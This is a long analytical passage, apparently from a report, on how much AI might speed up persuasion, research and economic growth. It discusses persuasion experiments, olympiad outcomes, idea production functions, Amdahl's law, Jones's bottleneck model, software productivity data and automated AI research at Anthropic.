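The main evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers compared participants' shifts in opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

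| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human participants except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

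The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, making more claims was associated with more persuasion, about as strongly for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones.

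The result with the slowed-down AI partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that the debaters were not much worse than the AI at choosing what to write. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters in few areas, and it mattered a great deal in persuasion by text, where a campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

None of this meets their condition about self-interest, because people give up nothing by changing their mind about a policy in a survey. In the fourth experiment, however, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a non-political chat, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

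Giving away up to a pound does not meet the condition either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity is weak evidence about dangerous requests, since people often donate voluntarily. The prediction about persuasion is therefore untested, and may remain so, because an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment in which an AI tries to persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

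The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

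### What machines might add anyway

Smith thinks machines may never be as much more intelligent than people as people are than dogs. He gives three reasons why they could still add a great deal.

One advantage of machines is numbers, since companies can keep adding machine workers while human birth rates fall. More workers help with jobs that can be divided up, such as checking a million documents, but they don't obviously help with forecasting. In the summer round of FutureEval, adding weaker bots made the team worse. The team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the team of the best ten did.

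Smith's next reason concerns tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. He argues that nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because each worker knows a few tricks and may not notice using them. Chinese firms have four decades of such experience in refining rare earths. An American refiner could put sensors throughout its plant and give its workers recording glasses and gloves. An AI could then combine what thousands of workers do and suggest improvements.

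This seems plausible, and the AI would not need to be cleverer than any of the workers. It would gain information that written text mostly leaves out. But the company would still have to test the suggestions in a real plant, and Smith expects many to fail.

Smith's most ambitious reason is that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too complicated for people to state. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language without much success. Then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can fully explain how. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas or turbulent air might also follow patterns that a machine could use but no person could put into words. If they do, he thinks, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with good tools can keep up, because people have to simplify an idea before they can explain it.

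Weather forecasting gives him some support. Programs that learned from decades of weather records now match or beat traditional physics simulations on many measures up to about ten days ahead, though chaos still limits how far ahead they can forecast. But those programs learned from a huge number of past days, and language models learned from a large part of everything people have written, while the United States has held only 60 presidential elections. If elections follow cloud laws, even a machine that could hold every pattern in memory would have few examples to learn the right one from.

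## Why more intelligence could mean more solutions

Chance has much less effect on whether a proof is correct than on who wins an election, so greater ability should matter more in mathematics than in forecasting. Economists can check this because all the contestants at each year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) face the same problems, and economists can look up what the contestants did afterwards.

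Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They recorded who earned a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's mathematical papers and the citations to them up to 2015.

### What ability adds

The average score was 16 points out of 42. After allowing for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications, 4.3 per cent more citations and a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics. Ten extra points correspond to about 30 per cent more publications and just over 50 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

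The differences were largest for exceptional achievements. Among people with mathematics doctorates, olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Only about nine of the contestants, or about 0.2 per cent, won one, so the ratio is based on very few people.

In mathematics, small differences among the very best pupils seem to matter a good deal. We would expect them to matter little if human ability were already close to the useful maximum, as Chollet suspects. But we can't tell from the scores whether the benefit continues above the best human, and they don't prove that ability is the cause. A pupil who loves mathematics will practise more, score higher and be more likely to stay in the subject. Olympiad problems also differ from research because they have known solutions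 and contestants have only a few hours to find them.

For the same reason, a machine's olympiad score is a poor guide to how well it will do research. A teenager who scores 35 points has probably shown persistence and an ability to learn unfamiliar things, which are useful to a mathematician. SU-01 also scored 35, but it had trained on thousands of similar problems.

Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced 34 per cent fewer publications (a difference in logarithms, or about 29 per cent in ordinary terms) and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Among medallists, Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that those from poorer countries had gone into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry instead.

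Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why olympiad contestants from poorer countries went on to publish less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and a talented person there may need to earn money sooner. Pupils there may also train harder for the contest, in which case the same score would mean slightly less ability. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all the poorer countries had matched the rich-country rate, the whole group would have produced about 10 per cent more publications and received 17 per cent more citations. The estimate leaves out everyone who never reached the olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but won 64 per cent of the gold medals.

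This finding supports the optimists by suggesting that people could produce far more research than they do, and that capable machines might make up some of the difference. But it also shows that equally able people can achieve very different amounts depending on their surroundings. A brilliant machine might achieve little if it lacks good data or anyone to act on its results, just as a brilliant teenager might without a university.

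### What numbers add

More minds could also produce more solutions even if none of them were unusually able. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer starts from the fact that an idea takes the same work to invent however many people use it. One person's design for a plough can serve a village or a continent. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

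Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history populations grew to the largest size that existing technology could support. Better technology therefore increased the population, which in turn led to further improvements in technology. Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate should have risen in proportion to its size, producing faster growth than exponential growth, where the rate stays constant.

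The historical estimates roughly fit this. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, growing by 0.06 per cent a year. By 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6 per cent, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent. The growth rate rose with population, though not in strict proportion.

Kremer's other test uses a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several parts of the world off from each other, so their inhabitants could no longer copy one another's inventions. He compared these regions around 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact:

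| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The larger regions, which could support more people from the start, also had more advanced technology. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have ranked in this order technologically only one time in 24.

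Four regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate. Large populations don't always produce a lot of research either. Kremer thinks low incomes held research back in China and India. A small country can also do well by using other people's inventions, as Belgium does.

Applied to AI, Kremer's argument implies that adding machine researchers of only average ability would still speed up invention. However, he assumes that each person has an independent chance of a good idea, whereas copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, as in Moshkov and colleagues' olympiad system. The variety of machine researchers may therefore matter as much as their number.

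### The forecasts

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He based this forecast on both the ability of AI systems and their number. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he imagined this progress preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and ending most cancers.

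The 5 to 10 years in Dario Amodei's prediction start only after "powerful AI" exists. The passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) includes this condition, but people often leave it out when they repeat the prediction. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also accepts that slow experiments and other constraints would still limit what so many geniuses could do.

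Other heads of AI companies have made looser predictions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within about ten years. Sam Altman said at the White House in January 2025 that diseases would be cured at an unprecedented rate as AI progressed, but gave no date. All three men run companies that need enormous investment, which is a reason to examine their forecasts carefully, though not to dismiss them.

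*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), cites the research organisation Forethought for the idea that AI might compress a century of progress across all technology into a decade once superintelligence arrives. This would be ten times the normal speed. Amodei's ranges allow anything from 5 times (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5).

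### When ideas get harder to find

Extra researchers achieve less if each discovery makes the next one harder. Economists describe this with an idea production function, a formula that relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. One version is

g = a × S × A^(−b)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The constant a covers everything else that makes research productive, such as good institutions. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, growth depends only on effort. If S is also the population, this is Kremer's basic model. If b is more than 0, every advance raises the effort needed to improve technology by another 1 per cent.

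The evidence strongly suggests that b is more than 0. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined industries, products and individual firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while the progress from each unit of effort fell sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

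These figures imply that b is roughly 0.2 for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Growth stayed roughly constant while research effort rose 18-fold, so three million raised to the power b is about 18. For a whole economy, b seems to be much higher, perhaps around 3. At that value, doubling the level of technology makes each further percentage gain take eight times as much research effort, because 2³ = 8.

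Suppose that b is 3, technology starts at a level of 1 and grows by 1 per cent in the first year, and research effort never changes. The formula then gives, after t years,

A³ = 1 + 3 × 0.01 × t

After 30 years, A³ is 1.9, so the level of technology, A, has risen from 1 to 1.24, and its growth has slowed to about half a per cent a year. With ten times the effort from the start, A³ would be 1 + 9 = 10, and A would be 2.15. If ideas had not become harder to find, ten times the effort would have multiplied technology by about 20.

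When ideas are harder to find, a century of research produces less progress, but that doesn't prevent a larger research effort from fitting the same progress into a decade. With the original effort, technology would reach 2.15 after 300 years. With ten times the effort, it would get there in 30, whatever the value of b.

The comparison is a little too generous, because human research effort would probably have grown during that century. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, the total would equal about 616 years of research at today's level, and doing that in a decade would take about 60 times today's effort. The calculation also assumes that extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and that AI can increase every part of research, including laboratory work.

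### When AI improves AI

So far S has either stayed the same or jumped once. It could keep growing if AI systems did research on AI, because each improvement would make the researchers more capable or cheaper to run. Keeping b at 3 and initial growth at 1 per cent for the original effort, the three cases compare as follows:

| Research effort | Technology after 30 years | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|
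| Stays the same | 1.24 times its start | 0.5% |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays the same | 2.15 times | 1% |
| Doubles every two years | about 14 times | about 12% |

In the last case, growth speeds up even though ideas are getting much harder to find, because effort is rising faster than the difficulty. By the end, effort is about 33,000 times its original level. No human workforce could grow like that, but a machine workforce might for a while if companies could get enough chips and electricity.

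The table treats the doubling of effort as given. If it comes from better AI, progress speeds up only if advances in technology increase effective research proportionally more than they increase the difficulty of further progress. Suppose b is 3, so that doubling the level of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. Growth accelerates if that doubling also produces more than eight times as much effective research, stays steady if it produces exactly eight times as much, and slows if it produces less. With b at 0.2, the same doubling would need to produce only about 15 per cent more research to keep growth steady.

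Chalmers's proportionality thesis was about the same race, but here we can see that settling it would require measuring b. Nobody has a reliable value of b for AI research.

Kremer describes a similar loop in human history, with people in place of machines. Better technology fed more people, who invented more technology. The loop broke in the twentieth century, when people became richer and chose to have fewer children. That will not happen with machines, but another step in their loop could similarly stop leading to the next.

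### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the feedback will probably weaken long before machines become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He says such an explosion requires very fast growth over a very long range, and that its defenders have not provided strong enough evidence for it, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

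Thorstad uses world population to warn against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the accelerating population growth that Kremer later studied, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty FDA-approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from the researchers, so machine researchers would face it too.

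He also expects physical limits to slow progress, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms wide. A single step that nobody can speed up could hold back the whole process too.

He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

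Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

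A defender of rapid growth can accept the fishing argument and still expect acceleration. Thorstad acknowledges that many of the models behind such forecasts already include diminishing returns. In the chip industry, improvements became 18 times harder to achieve, and the industry responded with 18 times as many researchers. The race described above depends on whether machines could keep increasing the number of researchers fast enough. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that they could, but no measurement that settles the question.

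His argument from linear gains is weaker because it depends on the units. In Ord's chess example, players' ratings have grown linearly while their odds of winning have grown exponentially, and nobody has established that ratings are the better measure of intelligence.

Thorstad wrote in 2024 that no one had offered a plausible measure of performance that showed consistent exponential growth. METR's measure of task length is now a reasonable candidate. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that the best systems can manage has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

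This answers part of the challenge. But companies also spent exponentially more on computing during those years, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from more intelligent designers. METR now thinks AI probably caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is closer to the evidence the defenders need. That evidence covers only about a year, so Thorstad could object to it as he did to Turing's computer.

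Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. For human problems, this concession may matter more than any of the arguments above, since a better malaria vaccine might need no more than that. Even if the most extreme forecasts are wrong, there would still be room for a great many useful discoveries.

### Direction, speed and scale

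Williams offers a helpful way to sort out the disagreement. He takes three predictions that are common among people who work on AI safety:

- AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every kind of mental work.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

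Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. For example, someone can agree that AI will do more and more AI research but expect the change to take thirty years instead of three. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he thinks even their best arguments only support a slower, more uneven or smaller change in the same direction. He also finds none of those arguments conclusive, and thinks governments and the public should plan for the possibility that the bolder predictions are right.

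He supports this with the forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching the olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025 at only 2.3 per cent. An AI reached it in July of that year. This is a good reason to avoid confident scepticism, although we would expect such surprises in mathematics, where answers are so easy to check. We can learn much less from the forecasters' mistake about how soon AI will cure a disease.

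The premise that more ability gives more solutions does not specify how many more. In the growth equation, the premise holds for any value of b, because extra effort always leaves technology further ahead than it would otherwise be. With b at 3, a single tenfold increase in effort puts technology about 74 per cent further ahead after 30 years. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's objections can still expect a gain of that kind, but has no reason to expect an end to most cancers within ten years.

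## How the slowest step limits the rate of progress

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so ten times the effort means ten times as much of everything research needs, from ideas to laboratory benches. Cheap machine intelligence would mostly supply the ideas. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compares this problem to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from extra pilots. He suggests studying the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much additional progress more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same.

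He lists five things that could hold back progress when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take a certain time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better.
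- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and a reasonable wish not to be harmed.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects these factors to slow powerful AI a great deal at first, and expects it to find ways round most of them later. He rejects both the idea that it would solve everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. But we can't tell from a list of obstacles whether powerful AI would make research twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

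### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have a simple rule for problems like this. Suppose a program takes ten hours to run, and engineers can speed up nine of those hours as much as they like but can do nothing about the other one. The program will always take at least an hour, so it can never run more than ten times faster. In general, if engineers make a fraction p of the work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

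1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In the example, speeding up the nine-hour part ten times makes the whole program 5.3 times faster. Speeding it up a hundred times makes the program 9.2 times faster, and no further speedup of that part can make the program ten times faster. The remaining hour is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

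### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Some of its tasks need people and others use machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up the laboratory depends on three things:

- the automation share, which is the fraction of the tasks that machines can perform
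- how productive the machines are at those tasks
- a number called θ (theta), which measures how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

If r is the output of each task, then the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines what kind of average this is. For example, suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. With θ at 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which also grows without limit. With θ at −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which never exceeds 2 because the other task's output stays at 1. As θ falls further, the result approaches the output of the worst task.

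Jones's main examples set θ at −1 and assume that machines account for a third of research spending. A third is a reasonable starting figure because wages make up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, though much of the remainder goes on buildings and materials.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, which make up a third of the work. Under Amdahl's law, removing that third would make research 1.5 times faster. In Jones's model, the laboratory also saves a third of its budget, and spending it on the remaining tasks makes them another 1.5 times faster. The total gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, while the rest still need things like particle accelerators and electricity, the gain falls to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

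The limit on the speed of research rises quickly when AI also takes over tasks from people. People's work makes up two thirds of the spending at the start. If AI takes over a quarter of their tasks and does them infinitely well, the tasks left to people make up half of the original spending, and research becomes 2 × 2 = 4 times faster. If AI takes over 90 per cent, the tasks left to people make up only a fifteenth, and the limit is 15 × 15 = 225 times the original speed.

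For a tenfold gain, the remaining human work must fall to 1/√10 of the original spending, or about 32 per cent. It starts at 67 per cent, so machines must take over slightly more than half of what researchers do. If they can't, research in this model won't become ten times faster, however intelligent the machines are.

Real machines will not be infinitely productive. Jones's full formula also covers smaller improvements. The following table applies it to a laboratory where machines do half of all tasks at the start. Each figure is the factor by which research speeds up.

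| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25 per cent | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Research would speed up as much if machines no better than today's took over 90 per cent of people's tasks as it would if machines became a hundred times better but took over none. Machines can be very useful without surpassing the best scientists, provided they can do most of what ordinary scientists do. The figure of 225 also depends heavily on how productive the machines are, and falls to 14 if they are only ten times as productive as now.

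These figures describe the first effect of better AI, and the gain in growth would shrink later as ideas got harder to find. Bottlenecks also occur at more than one level, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Even if research on solar cells became ten times faster, the economy would not grow ten times faster, because people also need houses, food and haircuts.

Modest gains still add up over a long period. If productivity growth rose by the factor of 1.44, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times today's instead of about 15.

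### How strongly research tasks depend on one another

All these limits change with θ. If θ is −0.5, machines that were infinitely productive at their present tasks would speed up research 3.4 times, and a tenfold gain would require them to take over about 30 per cent of human tasks. If θ is −3, the speed-up would be only 1.7 times, and a tenfold gain would require machines to take over about 73 per cent.

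Jones bases his figure of −1 mainly on a 2019 study of research teams, in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined how teams' results varied with their members across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ would be high if a team did about as well as its best member, and low if its weakest member held everyone back. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. Amdahl's law corresponds to the same value, because the speed of the whole system is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

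Jones also looks at what happened when machines vastly improved one part of research. Economists often invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, in statistical analysis. Jones writes that doing this by hand for a single large data set would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This suggests a low θ, although nobody has a good way to measure progress in economics.

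The right value probably differs between fields. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but to speed up drug development and particle physics much less. A proof checker can test a result in minutes, while an experiment might take years. The record in mathematics so far is consistent with his view.

### Intelligence saturation

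*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), extends this reasoning from the laboratory to the whole economy. It divides production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do without being physically present. A surgeon's work is physical by this definition, however much thought it requires.

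Physical work needs what Kording and Marinescu call effectors, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence helps to use effectors with less waste. A better driver digs a trench with fewer wrong movements, but even a perfect driver can't move more earth in an hour than the excavator can lift. Once no waste is left, further intelligence adds nothing, which they call saturation.

They expect intelligence to become plentiful long before robots and other effectors do. They report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price has halved only about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing.

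Their evidence that saturation has already begun is mixed. Lewis Terman's study followed children with IQs above 140, and many of them had fairly ordinary careers. Two boys who were tested for the study and rejected later won Nobel Prizes. But IQ tests may miss some of what makes a good scientist, and the olympiad results suggest that differences among the very best mathematicians matter a good deal. Kording and Marinescu also point out that computers and the internet added at most one percentage point to yearly economic growth, despite their extraordinary improvement. That is small compared with Moore's law but large for an economy that might otherwise grow by 2 per cent.

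They also cite a Danish study in which workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. The study covered earlier chatbots, which could do far fewer tasks than the agents of 2026.

Saturation follows from the assumption that the two sectors are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for less of the other. Kording and Marinescu take their value for how easily one can replace the other from studies of how factories combine workers and machinery. The limit rises or disappears if thinking can replace physical work, as when a video call replaces a flight or a simulated crash test replaces a real one. Optimists and sceptics about AI could therefore settle part of their disagreement by measuring how often such replacements work.

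### What the physicists cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a useful comparison because it brought many of the world's best physicists together at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts its total cost to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Los Alamos cost $74 million, or about 4 per cent of that. Some 80 per cent went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium.

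J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein adds that German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building the industry needed to make a bomb.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, applies this to AI in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026). He compares Los Alamos to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argues that geniuses can't build a power grid or a supply chain overnight. Similarly, Jones's formula, with θ at −1, implies that infinitely productive physicists at Los Alamos would have made the project only about 9 per cent faster, if the lab's share of the work equalled its share of the cost.

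That figure probably understates what better thinking could have done. Physicists and engineers also designed the plants, and the project built several kinds at once, partly because nobody knew which would work best. It spent $27 million on heavy water plants as a backup in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, so knowing this beforehand could have saved the money. The two largest uranium plants, which used different methods, each cost about a quarter of the budget. Cleverer people would still have needed plants to enrich uranium, but they might have needed fewer.

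### Software

Software is a good test of these models because AI writes code well and every stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

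The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Later agents edit whole files while the developer watches, and the newest work alone until they finish a task. For developers who used all three, output rose as follows:

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
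| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human effort that each later stage requires. Someone has to check that the new code is correct, integrate it with the existing code and decide what to release.

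They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next. If human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI output, developers would use only about 2.5 per cent less of it relative to that output. In Jones's terms, θ is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, so the stages depend on each other even more strongly than the tasks in his main examples.

Software users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

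A count of releases could miss some of the benefit. If AI lets a developer put twice as many features into each version, users get more while the number of releases stays the same. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only indirectly. Still, unmeasured improvements are unlikely to account for most of the difference between 17.3 and 1.3.

This bottleneck, code review, is mental work rather than a physical process, and software is one of the fields where Jones expects superintelligence to help most. The bottleneck could therefore disappear if AI learned to review code reliably, but training AI will not make cells divide faster.

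### AI research

AI companies are trying to remove this kind of bottleneck from their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

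The models' improvement has accelerated less. By Anthropic's figures, the length of task they can complete is doubling nearly twice as fast as before. Some of that acceleration must come from greater spending on computing, and it began before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the pattern resembles the one on GitHub, where the gain shrank at each step towards a finished product.

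If AI had taken over 80 per cent of researchers' tasks and did them infinitely well, Jones's formula with θ at −1 would allow a speed-up of about 56 times. But writing 80 per cent of the code is not the same as doing 80 per cent of the research. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust, and large experiments need scarce computer chips.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It now has Claude read proposed changes before engineers merge them. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, which is a useful improvement but would still have let most of them through.

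Full automation might not make AI research dramatically faster. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a model to estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one, according to The Korea Times. They assume that gains shrink as software approaches its limits.

### Ways round a bottleneck

The share of work that is automated can rise, which is probably the best reply to Jones's smaller numbers. Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist that analyses data, designs experiments and runs them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. If a simulation is accurate enough, a machine can skip some physical tests. Anthropic thinks capable robots might follow quickly once AI can improve itself.

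Some evidence suggests that machines can also take over more of the judgement in research. Anthropic gave Claude-based agents the AI safety problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one without losing much of the stronger model's ability. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23 per cent of the lost performance. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

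Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful approach, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged that the best model in April 2026 had a better idea than the researcher in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models improved on it only about 20 per cent of the time. The models seem to be better at avoiding some human mistakes than at matching good human judgement.

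New machines can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment on his paper that computers transformed key calculations in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important tasks. Someone has to calibrate each new instrument and decide what to look for with it.

Better reasoning could also reduce the number of experiments. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. His example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system it comes from, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. They first had to find out how the system worked, but some of the delay was probably because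 nobody had thought of using it this way.

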